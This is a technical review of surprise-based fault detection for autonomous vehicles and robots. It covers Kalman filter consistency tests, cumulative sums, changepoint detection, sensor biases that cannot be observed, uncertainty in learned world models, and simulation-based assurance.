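The filter with very high confidence in its prediction receives a reading five standard deviations out and moves its estimate by 2.5 cm. This produces less Bayesian surprise than an ordinary reading of 41 m does in the original filter. If the filter's confidence is misplaced, an alarm based on Bayesian surprise will not go off when it is needed. Wang, Zeng and colleagues call this stubbornness and illustrate it with the discovery of the J particle, whose unusually long lifetime would hardly have changed a belief based on many earlier particles.

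An improbable observation may give no reason to update a model. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* describes Itti and Baldi's example of a television showing random static. Any one pattern of static is extremely improbable, so its Shannon surprise is very high. But once a viewer has concluded that the television is showing static, further patterns don't change her beliefs.

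For the unsure filter with a precise sensor, by contrast, a reading of 41 m is well within expectations, but it narrows the belief so much that Bayesian surprise is 1.93 nats, which trips the alarm set at 1.37. Even a reading of exactly 40 m would give 1.81 nats. A car that has just come round a bend learns a lot from its first readings, and an alarm on Bayesian surprise would treat this ordinary learning as a fault.

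For the filter with a very noisy sensor model, the chi-squared test would not flag a reading until it was 66 m out. Shannon surprise is higher than before, at 4.04 nats, but every reading scores at least 3.91 nats under this model. An engineer could therefore silence any of these alarms by raising the noise level in the sensor model, so an assurance case that counts the absence of surprise as evidence also has to show that the model makes sharp predictions.

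*Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) proposes confidence-corrected surprise, which can be high even when a confident filter barely changes its belief. It compares the current belief with the one that would be formed from the reading alone, starting from a flat prior. For the 50 m reading, this comes to 16.9 nats in the original filter and 15.0 in the very confident one, so the alarm no longer depends on how far the filter updates. Learned world models need such a correction more. Zollicoffer and colleagues measure the divergence between encoder and predictor, a form of Bayesian surprise that is small both when the observation matches the prediction and when the encoder has ignored the observation.

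### Errors that add up

A single-reading test misses faults that make every error slightly too large. The sum of d² over *n* independent readings follows a chi-squared distribution with *n* degrees of freedom, so the average should be close to 1. Over 50 readings, or five seconds at ten readings a second, a correct filter gives an average between 0.65 and 1.43 about 95% of the time. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that rain raises the sensor's true variance from 3 to 12 while the filter's noise model stays at 3. About one reading in twelve will exceed 10.83, which might look like a run of glitches, but the average of d² settles near 3.6 and shows that the noise model is wrong. An average below the lower limit shows that the filter's predicted variance is too large. If the predicted variance is 400 and the true one is 4, the average will be near 0.01.

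Errors can also persist in one direction. Suppose the car ahead brakes and the gap closes at 15 metres per second, while the filter's motion model still uses a closing speed of 10. Each prediction adds half a metre to the error, and each correction removes a quarter of the total. Within about a second, the predicted gap is close to 2 metres too long, where the two effects balance. That error is only one standard deviation, so few individual readings look suspicious, but even after each correction the world model still places the car ahead 1.5 metres too far away.

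When a Kalman filter's models are right, its successive errors are uncorrelated, a property that engineers call whiteness. To test for it, they multiply each error by the one before, add up the products and divide by the sum of the squared errors. Over 100 readings, a correct filter should give a result between about −0.2 and 0.2. In the braking example the result is around 0.5, because most of the errors have the same sign. Subtracting the average error first, as many statistics packages do, removes this evidence. Collecting the readings takes ten seconds, so the test is better suited to checking the filter's health than to responding to an emergency.

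A cumulative sum can respond sooner. Divide each prediction error by its expected standard deviation to get *z*, and keep two running totals:

- For readings that are too long: c⁺ₜ = max(0, c⁺ₜ₋₁ + zₜ − ½)
- For readings that are too short: c⁻ₜ = max(0, c⁻ₜ₋₁ − zₜ − ½)

The system raises an alarm when either total passes a threshold. Subtracting ½ at each step pulls the totals back toward zero when there is only ordinary noise, while a lasting error of one standard deviation still raises one of them by about ½ per step. The amount subtracted determines what size of error the test catches best, so an engineer has to decide in advance how large a lasting error matters.

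### Delay and false alarms

Ten readings a second make 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 36 false alarms an hour for a single distance. A car that tracks 20 objects would have 720, or one every five seconds. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes real faults harder to catch. The table compares the chi-squared test on single readings with the pair of cumulative sums in the braking example, with delay counted from when the error reaches its full 2 m. The figures for the sums use a standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund.

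| False alarms per hour, one distance | Threshold for d² | Average delay, single readings | Threshold for the sums | Average delay, cumulative sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 10.83 | 9 seconds | 5.7 | 1.2 seconds |
| 1 | 17.6 | 2.3 minutes | 9.3 | 1.9 seconds |
| 1 in 100 hours | 26.4 | 95 minutes | 13.9 | 2.8 seconds |

With the strictest setting, the 50 m reading would count as noise, because its d² of 25 is below the threshold. A stricter setting weakens the cumulative sums much less, since their delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. Moving from the first row to the last still adds 1.6 seconds to their delay, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 45 m. They are also poor at catching a single large error. The 50 m reading adds 4.5 to the first total, which is not enough to set off an alarm on any row if the total starts at zero. An engineer who wants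 to detect both kinds of fault has to run both tests and accept the false alarms of each.

All these rates assume Gaussian noise. Radar reflections and mistaken detections produce large errors far more often than Gaussian noise would, so a real car will have more false alarms than the table predicts. Its designers therefore have to set thresholds from recorded data.

### Has the world changed?

An improbable reading does not by itself show that the world has changed, because the reading may be just as improbable if it has. The Bayes factor surprise therefore divides the reading's probability after a change by its probability without one. Suppose that if another car cuts in or the car ahead leaves the lane, the new gap is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 m. The Bayes factor is then about 0.06 for a reading of 41 m and 13,450 for 50 m. *Learning in Volatile Environments with the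 Bayes Factor Surprise* (2019) shows that the Bayes factor depends only on the difference between the reading's Shannon surprise under the current belief and under the belief that would apply after a change. For the 50 m reading, the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor is 14.1 − 4.6 = 9.5, and the choice of length unit cancels out.

To turn the Bayes factor *B* into a probability, the system also needs *h*, the chance of a change before any one reading:

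probability of a change = hB / (1 − h + hB)

The 50 m reading makes a change 93% probable if changes occur once in a thousand readings, but 12% probable if they occur once in a hundred thousand. The result depends heavily on that rate, which the designer has to supply and which differs between a quiet motorway and a city street.

Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that, for a world that is constant between abrupt changes, exact Bayesian updating blends the ordinary update with a new belief formed from the reading alone, in these proportions. In the distance example, with *h* at one in a thousand, the blend has a mean of 49.5 m, whereas the Kalman filter moves only to 42.5 m. The blend is much more accurate if the gap really is 50 m, but if the reading was a glitch, the car now overestimates the gap by nearly 10 m. Shinohara, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Reduction and Nullification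 in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference*, point out that it is generally impossible to tell from a single large error whether the state has changed or the observation is an outlier.

Later readings can settle the matter. Bayesian online changepoint detection, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay published in 2007, keeps a probability for every possible run length *r*, the number of readings since the last change. Write wₜ(r) for the weight on a run of length *r* after reading yₜ. Each new reading either starts a run or extends one:

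- A new run: wₜ(1) = h · p₀(yₜ) · Σᵣ wₜ₋₁(r)
- A longer run: wₜ(r + 1) = (1 − h) · p(yₜ | the previous r readings) · wₜ₋₁(r)

Here p₀ is the probability of the reading immediately after a change. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities. Each run length needs its own filter, based only on the readings in that run, so a practical program drops very improbable lengths.

After the 50 m reading, the weights are 93% on a new run and 7% on the old one. Suppose whatever is ahead keeps closing at 10 metres per second. If the next reading is 39 m, it fits the old run far better, and the old run's weight recovers to 99%. If the next reading is 49 m, the new run's weight rises above 99.9%. One more reading, a tenth of a second later, is enough to tell the two explanations apart here because they predict gaps several metres apart. Gradual changes, such as the slow loss of tyre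 grip, are not so easy to separate, and the assumption of abrupt changes suits them poorly.

### Mutual information surprise

Wang, Zeng and colleagues argue that measures of single readings cannot tell whether a system is still learning. They illustrate the problem with a dart thrown at a board on which every spot is equally likely. Each result has a high Shannon surprise, but nobody learns anything from it. They propose to watch the mutual information between the inputs *x* that a system chooses and the outputs *y* that it observes:

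I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y | x)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so mutual information is the amount by which knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output. Mutual information surprise is the change in the estimate of *I* when *m* new observations join the *n* old ones. The test compares it with the range

ln((n + m)/n) ± √(2m ln(2/ρ)) · ln(n + m)/(n + m)

where *ρ* is the accepted false-alarm rate. With 100 old observations, 20 new ones and *ρ* at 10%, the estimate may change by anything from −0.25 to 0.62 nats. A fall below the range suggests that learning has stalled or that the noise has grown. A rise above it suggests less noise, a discovery, or exploration that has outrun verification.

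In six simulations, the system sampled the function "*x* modulo 10", the last digit of a whole number. The measure stayed within its range during normal exploration. It fell below that range when the system sampled one point a hundred times or received random outputs, and rose above it when sampling was very widely spread, when noise disappeared and when the function produced new values. The theory predicted these results. Shannon and Bayesian surprise gave erratic or steadily drifting values, but the comparison put them at a disadvantage because both relied on a smooth statistical model of a function that jumps at every tenth number.

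A second simulation used the measure to direct ten mobile sensors that mapped pollution from a growing number of sources. When the relationship between place and pollution seemed to have changed, the system split its data into old and new, continued with both, and dropped whichever first produced a surprise. The average squared error fell by 24% to 76%, depending on the sampling method, and the original methods still did worse with 25 readings per step instead of ten. A rival rule, which discarded all earlier data when the running total of Shannon surprise passed 2.3, did much worse than no such rule. It discards data almost constantly because it never subtracts the surprise expected from noise, and two ordinary readings in the distance example already add up to 3.5. Its failure is therefore little evidence of how a cumulative sum that subtracts expected surprise would perform.

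The proof behind the range assumes that observations are few compared with the number of possible inputs and outputs, but the first simulations had 100 observations and most of them had ten possible outputs. Wang, Zeng and colleagues replace the centre of the range for this case. However, they derive the replacement for a function without noise, and two of the six simulations have random outputs.

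A bigger difficulty for cars is that the measure responds to repetitive data, even when there is no danger. If the first 100 samples cover the ten digits evenly, another 100 samples of a single point lower the mutual information from 2.30 to about 1.68 nats, although the function has not changed and the system has forgotten nothing. A car that follows the same lorry for ten minutes collects equally repetitive data without being in danger. The test also needs at least two new observations, so it cannot react to the first reading of a pedestrian. It seems better suited to robots that choose where to take measurements, as in the pollution study, than to emergency alarms in cars.

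### What to compare: pixels, objects or latent states

The measures so far start from a given reading, but an engineer can compare prediction and observation at several stages of perception. A pixel-level comparison happens before any detector interprets the image, so it can respond to things the detector would fail to identify. It also responds to many harmless changes. Gorlo and colleagues give the example of leaves rustling in the wind, which keep pixel errors high however often a robot has seen them. But a pedestrian 60 m away may fill only about 650 of the two million pixels in a camera frame, so even if the model gets every one of them wrong, the average error over the frame hardly changes.

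Jha and colleagues favour measuring surprise at the level of detected objects, where errors have units that people can check, such as metres, and an absence can count as a surprise. They argue that when an overturned lorry hides vehicles the autonomous car had been tracking, their disappearance will cause surprise even if the detector does not recognise the lorry. If the detector finds a visible car 80% of the time, one missed detection produces only 1.6 nats of Shannon surprise, but three cars vanishing in the same frame produce 4.8, provided that the detector's misses are independent.

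But the object tracker can hide such errors. Many trackers do not pair a detection with an object if d² is too large, so the 50 m reading would never reach the filter for the car ahead. The tracker would instead record a missing detection and an unexpected new object, and a surprise measure has to count both. An object that the detector never reports causes no error at this level, because the model does not predict it either.

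Learned world models can make the comparison in their latent state. Gorlo and colleagues use V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video to predict hidden parts of a scene from the visible parts. It condenses the last 64 frames into 1,024 numbers. Their robot calculates how many standard deviations each number lies from its recent average, and surprise is the mean of these distances. The robot stores a short episode when surprise peaks above a threshold based on how much it typically varies. With these memories, the robot answered 79.6% of questions about its journeys correctly, compared with 76.1% when it stored the same number of episodes at regular or random times.

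This suggests that latent surprise picks out events that people later ask about, which is much easier than detecting hazards. The robot stores just over one episode a minute, and a needless one only uses memory, but a car could not brake that often. Averaging also dilutes an error concentrated in a few numbers. If the 1,024 numbers varied independently, a jump of five standard deviations in one of them would raise the mean by about a fifth of its normal fluctuation. A hazard that affects many of the numbers would stand out more, but the encoder's design doesn't show which hazards those are. The encoder is trained to discard unpredictable detail such as moving leaves, and it may also discard a child's foot showing beneath a parked van.

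## How can a system be wrong without being surprised?

A system is wrong without being surprised when one fault distorts both its predictions and the readings it compares them with. Jha and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that cannot detect red cars. Its sensors report no red cars, so its world model contains none and predicts none in the next frame. The next readings match this prediction, so the prediction error stays small until the car hits a red car.

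Jha and colleagues call a perception fault systemic if it covers a significant region of inputs and lasts for a significant time. A detector that makes every bounding box 10% too small or mistakes stop signs for something else has a systemic fault. A local fault, such as one bad radar reflection, passes quickly and is contradicted by the model built from earlier readings, but nothing in those readings contradicts a systemic fault. The most basic branch of their assurance case is the claim that small prediction errors guarantee a safely approximate model, and they name systemic misperception as the main hazard to that claim.

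Some scenes reveal the blindness. Like the overturned lorry in the last section, an unseen red car can hide vehicles that the system was tracking, and other drivers will brake and swerve around something that isn't in the system's model. Surprise depends on whether the missing object affects anything else in the model, and a single red car parked on an empty road does not.

### Biases that no test can find

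For a linear filter, it is possible to prove that some errors never show up. Suppose the state evolves as xₖ₊₁ = M xₖ + ηₖ, where the matrix *M* describes the motion and ηₖ is random. The sensor reads yₖ = H xₖ + b + εₖ, where *H* turns a state into a reading, εₖ is noise and *b* is a constant bias that the filter's model leaves out. Now suppose that some offset *z* to the state has two properties:

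- The dynamics leave it unchanged: M z = z
- Its effect on the readings equals the bias: H z = b

Imagine a second world in which the state is always x′ₖ = xₖ + z and the sensor is accurate. Then

x′ₖ₊₁ = M xₖ + ηₖ + z = M (xₖ + z) + ηₖ = M x′ₖ + ηₖ

yₖ = H xₖ + H z + εₖ = H x′ₖ + εₖ

The second world follows the filter's model exactly and produces readings identical to those from the first. The filter calculates its predictions from the readings, so the prediction errors are also identical, and any test on those errors must give the same result in both worlds.

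*Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction* (Bach, 2026) gives a related result for errors in the motion model, drawn from weather forecasting. It studies a Kalman filter whose forecasts contain a constant bias. Forecasters often estimate such a bias from the filter's average correction and subtract it. Bach proves that repeating this procedure drives the average prediction error to zero, but the remaining bias can be equivalent to a constant offset in directions of the state that the observations do not measure. With linear dynamics, no method can detect this remaining bias from the observations alone, even one that adds the bias to the state and estimates it, so a system that tunes itself until its errors average zero can still be biased.

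If the distance sensor on the car from the earlier sections reads 3 m too long, a true gap of 40 m reads as 43 m. The gap changes by a known amount plus some noise at each step, so the 3 m offset carries over unchanged, and both conditions hold with z = 3. A filter that started from this sensor's readings also predicts 43 m, and its prediction errors average zero. The average of d² is close to 1, successive errors are uncorrelated, and the cumulative sums behave as they would with a perfect sensor. The filter reports a standard deviation of 0.87 m around an estimate that is 3 m too long. A planner that aims to stop 2 m behind the car ahead would drive 1 m into it, because the sensor would still read 3 m at contact.

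A bias that appears suddenly, perhaps after a knock to the sensor's mounting, does show briefly in the prediction errors. With a gain of 0.25, they average 3 m at first, then 2.25 m, then 1.7 m, and fall below half a metre within a second. This would raise the cumulative-sum test's running total by only about 2.1, and the lowest alarm threshold in the last section was 5.7. Even an ideal test, given the size of the bias and the time of the knock, would yield about 2.6 nats of evidence on average, which multiplies the odds of a fault by about 13. Another hour of data would add almost nothing, because the filter would already have absorbed the bias into its estimate.

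The condition on the dynamics matters. Suppose the car's cruise control pulls the gap back towards 40 m, removing a tenth of any deviation at each step, and the filter's motion model includes this. The offset no longer carries over unchanged, so with the same gain the biased sensor leaves an average prediction error of about 0.9 m, which the tests would eventually detect. They would not identify its cause, because an accurate sensor and a cruise control that aims for 43 m would give the same readings. Bach makes the same point about forecasts, where the average correction mixes observation bias with model bias.

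Errors of scale can also go unnoticed. If a sensor reads 10% short, a gap of 40 m closing at 10 m/s looks like 36 m closing at 9 m/s. The two estimates are consistent because the filter derives the speed from the same readings as the distance. The braking needed to match the speed of the car ahead is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap, so the car calculates 1.13 m/s² when it needs 1.25 m/s². It therefore brakes too gently, even though placing the other car nearer seems to make the model more cautious. Some biases that are undetectable at a steady speed show up when the system acts. In this case, once the car brakes, the measured closing speed falls by only 90% of the expected amount, which can cause surprise unless the filter attributes the discrepancy to braking by the car ahead.

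### Adding another sensor

Suppose engineers fit a second distance sensor that is unbiased and has the same noise variance of 3. An offset in the gap shifts both readings equally, so it cannot explain a difference caused by a 3 m bias in the first sensor. That difference averages 3 m, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 m. One pair of readings is weak evidence of bias, but the average difference over ten pairs, collected in a second, lies nearly four of its own standard deviations from zero.

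The filter has to check each sensor separately to detect this. If it weights them equally, it settles on a gap 1.5 m too long, and the prediction errors average +1.5 m for one sensor and −1.5 m for the other, which cancel when added together. The disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong, because the readings would be the same if the gap were 3 m longer and the other sensor read 3 m short. A third sensor can identify the faulty one by majority vote, provided that only one of the three is faulty.

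If both sensors read 3 m too long, an estimate that is also 3 m too long fits all the readings, so the filter can't detect the fault, just as it couldn't with one sensor. This can happen even when both sensors work correctly. Suppose a lorry carries thin steel beams that stick out 3 m behind its tailgate, and both the radar and the lidar measure the distance to the tailgate. Both readings are accurate and they agree, but the gap to the beams is 3 m shorter. When biases are only partly shared, the disagreement between the sensors can understate the error. With biases of 3 m and 2 m, the sensors disagree by only 1 m while the filter's estimate is 2.5 m wrong.

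*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) traces the difficulty to an older theory of faults in computers with many processors. A system is *t*-diagnosable if its internal checks can always identify every faulty component as long as no more than *t* are faulty. What makes detection hard is that several components can give incorrect results that are consistent with each other. (The cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground in 1995, is a case from outside robotics.)

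Satellite navigation engineers use the term "hazardously misleading information" for a large error that produces only a small discrepancy. They set a limit on the acceptable error and a maximum probability of exceeding it without an alarm. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) applies this approach to a camera that estimates its own position. A fault that imitates a change of position can shift the estimate by any amount without changing the residual, which is the mismatch between readings and estimate. Without assumptions about which faults can occur, no finite bound on the error can therefore be guaranteed. The method obtains a finite bound by listing the possible faults and bounding the risk from each. An assurance case that relies on such a bound also has to justify the list of faults.

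The second sensor may be available only part of the time. *Invariant Stochastic Filtering on SE(3) for Inertial-Encoder State Estimation* (2026) describes a robot arm whose gyroscopes, which measure rotation, have a slowly drifting bias. The filter can estimate this bias as long as it also receives joint angles. Without joint angles, the bias is unobservable, and the filter sets the bias gain to zero, which holds the last estimate. This is sensible, but the true bias may keep drifting, and no prediction error will reveal the drift until the joint angles return. A safety filter that widens its margins in response to observed error would not widen them for this drift in the meantime.

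### Learned models that are confidently wrong

A learned world model has no matrix *H* from which an engineer could work out the invisible offsets, so researchers look for signs of uncertainty inside the model. Two 2026 studies tested such signs and reached seemingly opposed conclusions. One found that uncertainty falls while the model goes wrong, and the other found that a model's failures are predictable.

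In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) examined the recurrent state-space model, the architecture behind the Dreamer programs. They trained it five times on each of four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run. They also trained an ensemble of five small networks to predict the next latent state. Predictions from such an ensemble tend to agree where training data were plentiful and disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. From each run, they chose ten starting states with very low disagreement and ten with very high. The model then predicted the next 50 steps from each starting state without further observations, while a simulator carried out the same actions to show where the body would really have been.

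The error grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. From familiar states, disagreement between the five networks stayed low throughout. From unfamiliar ones, it started high but soon fell to the same level, even as the imagined body moved further from the simulated one. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which imagined states drift towards regions that the training data covered well, where the networks agree even though the simulated body is elsewhere. The model also predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator, probably because a trained robot performs well in the well-covered regions.

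Some of the fall in disagreement could come from how the states were selected, since states chosen for an extreme score tend to have less extreme scores afterwards, whatever the model does. This selection effect cannot explain why the error grew from familiar states while the disagreement stayed flat, which is the more worrying result for safety. The evidence for the attractor is weaker. It consists of two-dimensional plots from the best training run on each task, and Berger and colleagues present it as an observation rather than a definitive finding.

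When the model received an observation at every step, its predictions from familiar states stayed accurate and its errors from unfamiliar states shrank. The failure therefore arises when the model predicts ahead without new observations, as it must when a monitor checks a plan several seconds into the future. No sensor data exist for those seconds yet, so the monitor can't measure prediction error and has only the model's uncertainty to go by. Low disagreement at the end of a long predicted sequence is poor evidence that the sequence is right.

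Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, are more optimistic. They call an imagined future a hallucination if it looks plausible but departs from reality. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks, using a collection of 427 hours of video that covers 210 tasks in all, and kept ten tasks back as unseen. They found three kinds of failure:

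- In perceptual hallucination, the model's encoding of the current image is already wrong. An unfamiliar maze may come out with the player and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from training.
- In action-marginalised hallucination, the predicted future hardly depends on the action.
- In scene-diverging hallucination, impossible events occur in the sequence, such as a ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

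Of these, the maze is most like the red cars. A planner that trusted the encoding would steer through a wall the model left out. The error is in the encoding, so it exists before the model makes any prediction.

Hansen and Wang tested three warning signals that need no labelled examples. The first decodes the predicted latent state into an image, re-encodes that image and measures how much the state has changed. The second measures how unsteady the prediction is while the network computes it. The third repeats the prediction with different random noise and measures the spread. They divided each signal by the amount of movement in the scene, because movement raises all three. Over 9,000 test sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with prediction quality, so higher signals tended to accompany worse predictions.

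Hansen and Wang also measured how well each signal separated failures from successes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The signals scored 0.87 to 0.89 for ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for diverging scenes. These are good scores, but the amount of movement in the scene scored 0.80 and 0.93 by itself, so the signals added almost nothing to it for diverging scenes. The scores were aggregated by task, so the scores are weaker evidence about any one dangerous moment. Hansen and Wang did not report such a score for perceptual hallucination, the kind of failure that a car blind to red cars would have.

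There is indirect evidence for that kind. On the ten unseen tasks, the re-encoding signal averaged 3.86 before any further training. It fell to 1.14 after the model had trained on 50 new sequences per task, collected by seeking out situations where the signal was high. Over the same training, the average quality of the reconstructed images rose from 17 to 36 decibels. The signal is therefore high, on average, in environments where the encoder fails. But an average over whole environments could hide individual scenes where the encoder substitutes a familiar scene and re-encoding barely changes the result, so the signal stays low.

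Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination depends mainly on data coverage. Sampling all training tasks equally, instead of in proportion to their length, reduced all three signals and improved the predictions. In a comparison more relevant to perception, they retrained parts of the model on data from random actions in the unseen tasks. Retraining only the part that predicts the future left the predictions far worse than repeating the last frame, but retraining the encoder and decoder as well made them better than repeating it. A predictor cannot make up for an encoder that has already replaced the scene. The experiments used simulated tasks without sensor noise, and the remedy requires someone to identify which environments are missing from the data.

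The two studies are compatible because they test different properties of the model's uncertainty. Hansen and Wang's signals rank short sequences by how wrong they are likely to be. Berger and colleagues follow single sequences for twice as many steps and find that uncertainty does not rise as fast as the error. Errors are easiest to foresee while the latent state still looks unfamiliar. Once the imagined state has drifted into a familiar region, that warning sign is gone. It may be missing from the start if the encoder maps the observation to a familiar state.

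*MEND* (2026) describes an automatic repair method in which a detector finds suspicious patches of a predicted latent state and moves them, step by step, towards states it classifies as valid, leaving the confident patches alone. This may well help when a suspicious patch is a mistake, but if the patch correctly predicts something rare, the repair could replace it with something common and remove the warning at the same time.

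### Comparing the model with a known world

Since the system's own errors cannot rule out systemic faults, the evidence has to come from a source that has access to the truth by some other route. Jha and colleagues propose a simulator. In a 2022 talk, they set out the test in steps:

- Build a simulated world in which the position of every object is on record.
- Render it as sensor data and pass the data through the perception software under test.
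- Let the system build and maintain its world model by predicting and correcting.
- Compare that model with the simulated world.
- Repeat this millions of times, and check that failures are few and do not persist over many frames.

The proof above doesn't apply to this test because the comparison doesn't pass through the sensors. Checking against the record immediately reveals a distance that reads 3 m too long or a missing red car. The comparison should be used to find errors that make an unsafe plan appear safe, not to confirm that the average error is small.

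Jha and colleagues suggest a few million miles of simulated travel, with rain and fog added to some of the images. They distinguish this from the much larger mileage needed to find rare combinations of events, because systemic faults cover a significant region of inputs and should turn up early. A standard bound shows how far this holds. If each trial fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of no failure in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

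p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After *n* trials without failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, which is 3 in 1,000 after a thousand trials and 3 in a million after a million. The 95% means that if the true rate were higher than this bound, fewer than one such series in twenty would pass without a failure. About 3,000 trials give a 95% chance of finding a complete blind spot that affects one scene in a thousand, so Jha and colleagues are right that the test is practical for large blind spots.

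Small or partial blind spots are harder to find. If a detector misses every red car in low winter sun, and that situation makes up one scene in a million, it has a 37% chance of passing a million trials. If the situation is a hundred times as common but the detector misses only 2% of the cars in it, the chance of passing is 13%. A fault that appears only with snow on the traffic signs barely changes a national average, but it may affect a car in a mountain town every day. Engineers can reduce this problem by testing each colour, season and type of road user separately, but each test needs its own *n*. The count of trials also starts again after a repair, because retraining a network can change its behaviour on scenes it used to get right.

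The bound assumes independent trials, but successive frames are far from independent. Suppose a test uses a million frames, taken ten times a second from 20-second scenes. That is 5,000 scenes of 200 frames each. If the detector sees a given red car in either all the frames of a scene or none of them, each scene counts as only one trial. The bound is then 3 in 5,000 instead of 3 in a million, or 200 times weaker. The scenes may not be independent either. If every red car in the simulator uses the same digital paint, a thousand scenes with red cars test the detector on only one shade of red.

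The simulator's own gaps set a limit that no number of trials can overcome. Let *g* be the share of real situations that the simulator cannot produce. In the rest, the bound is still 3/n, but in the gap the system might fail every time, so all that the test supports is

real failure rate ≤ (1 − g) · 3/n + g

If the gap *g* is one situation in a thousand, the result can never fall below one failure in a thousand. Nobody can measure *g* directly, because it consists of what the simulator's builders left out. The formula also assumes that a rendered red car affects the network exactly as a real one does, which is doubtful for networks this fragile.

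Wang and colleagues add that the quality of a simulator's evidence depends on both its coverage and its independence from the system under test. The assumptions of a physics-based simulator can be stated openly, whereas a learned simulator also depends on its training data and on how well it generalises. Suppose a company trains a simulator on recordings from its own fleet and uses its own detector to label the objects. If the detector misses red cars, the labels omit them, and the simulator's record of its world may too. The comparison then shows no difference, for the same reason that two distance sensors with the same bias agree. Real scenes that surveyors have measured or people have labelled by hand provide much less data than a simulator, but they don't inherit the detector's errors.

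### Testing whether the alarm works

Comparison in simulation can show that systemic faults are rare, but the assurance case also needs evidence that other faults cause surprise. Jha and colleagues call this a critical next step and suggest fault injection, in which engineers disturb either the interpretation of a sensor's data or the simulated world it senses. Engineers might delete a car from the detector's output, freeze a camera image or add 3 m to a distance. For each fault, they would record whether the system registers surprise, how long it takes and how wrong the model has become by then.

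How easily a fault can be detected depends on how it begins as well as on its size. The sudden bias of 3 m gave an ideal test about 2.6 nats of evidence. If the bias instead builds up evenly over a minute, the prediction error averages only 2 cm while the bias grows, one hundredth of the error's standard deviation, and the total evidence is about 0.03 nats. A test programme that injected only sudden faults would therefore overstate what the alarm can do. If the proof is right, some injected faults, such as a bias shared by both sensors from the start, should cause no surprise at all. Engineers have to list these among the faults they exclude by other means, and tests should not require an alarm for them.

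*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) applies the method to Apollo, Baidu's driving software, using several realistic failures recreated in a driving simulator. The monitors compare the outputs of different components and infer which have failed. They identified the faulty components more accurately than the baseline methods, with negligible extra computation, and could have prevented accidents in some of the scenarios. The paper also derives a maximum number of faults that can be correctly identified in a given system.

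The 3/n bound applies here as well. If 300 injected faults of one kind all cause surprise, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the alarm misses fewer than 1% of such faults. This claim covers only the kinds of fault they thought to inject, and real faults are not limited to those. The red-car case is worrying because nobody would have chosen to look for it.

### Do different sensors fail independently?

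A second sensor helps only if it does not fail in the same way at the same time as the first. Jha and colleagues assume that different classes of sensor fail independently. Their example is a low sun, which dazzles cameras but does not affect radar. They do not make the same assumption about several neural networks that read the same images, because they see no reason to think those networks fail independently.

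The best-known experiment on this question tested ordinary software. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 versions of one program, which students at two universities, working separately, had written from the same specification. They ran each version on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But programmers who had never spoken to each other had made mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Two or more versions failed together on more than 1,200 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced.

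A model by Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller, published in 1989, explains why. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that a program developed by method A fails on input *x*, and θ_B(x) the same for method B. Even if the two development efforts are completely separate, the probability that both programs fail on a randomly chosen input is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) · P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. The same is true of sensors. Suppose a camera and a radar each fail in 1% of frames. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 10,000 frames. Now suppose that both fail only in heavy rain, which falls 2% of the time, and that each then fails in half the frames, independently of the other. They fail together in 2% × ½ × ½ of all frames, or once in 200, which is fifty times as often.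 The covariance is negative if, for example, the camera fails only in low sun and the radar only in tunnels. They then never fail together, which is better than independence.

The model thus gives engineers a reason to choose sensors with different weaknesses, and Jha and colleagues' example of sun and radar is sound, but the model does not give an estimate of the benefit. Bloomfield and Rushby, who cite Littlewood and Miller, think there is little doubt that diverse components are generally more reliable than a single one, but that it is difficult to demonstrate the benefit in a particular case and estimate its size. Knight and Leveson showed that developing programs separately is not enough to make their failures independent. Their programs all read the same inputs, however, so the result cannot be used to estimate how often a camera and a radar fail together.

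Suppose a camera system and a radar system each pass 3,000 independent trials, so that each has a failure rate below one in a thousand with 95% confidence. If the failures are independent, multiplying the two rates gives a joint rate of one in a million. If engineers cannot show independence, they can claim only that the joint rate is below one in a thousand, because the systems cannot fail together more often than either one fails. To support one in a million directly, they need about three million trials in which both systems face the same situation. A simulator can run that many, but the trials support the claim only if each simulated storm degrades both the camera image and the radar signal. If the simulated rain affects only the images, the two systems will seem to fail independently in the test but will fail together in real rain.

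## How well do surprise detectors work?

In the best published tests, surprise detectors catch more than 90% of failures. But experimenters staged most of those failures, and a surprise score that works on one robot can be almost useless on another.

### Objects out of place

Roy, Cobb and colleagues (2022), a team that included Susmit Jha, ran the first test of the 2020 proposal. In *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models*, they built a monitor with a feature layer and a scene layer and tested each separately.

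The feature layer monitors an image classifier, a neural network that gives each picture one label. For each label, it stores the average and spread of the classifier's internal features over the training images, and how much each feature usually contributes to that label. It measures how far a new image lies from these averages, using a distance based on the vector form of d². If the image's features or their contributions lie further out than those of 95% of the training images, the monitor treats the label as unreliable.

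Roy and colleagues tested the classifiers on images from collections not used in training, such as house numbers for a classifier of animals and vehicles. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the feature layer rejected 84% to 98% of unfamiliar ones. An older method, which uses a similar distance but ignores the contributions, did better in two of the five comparisons.

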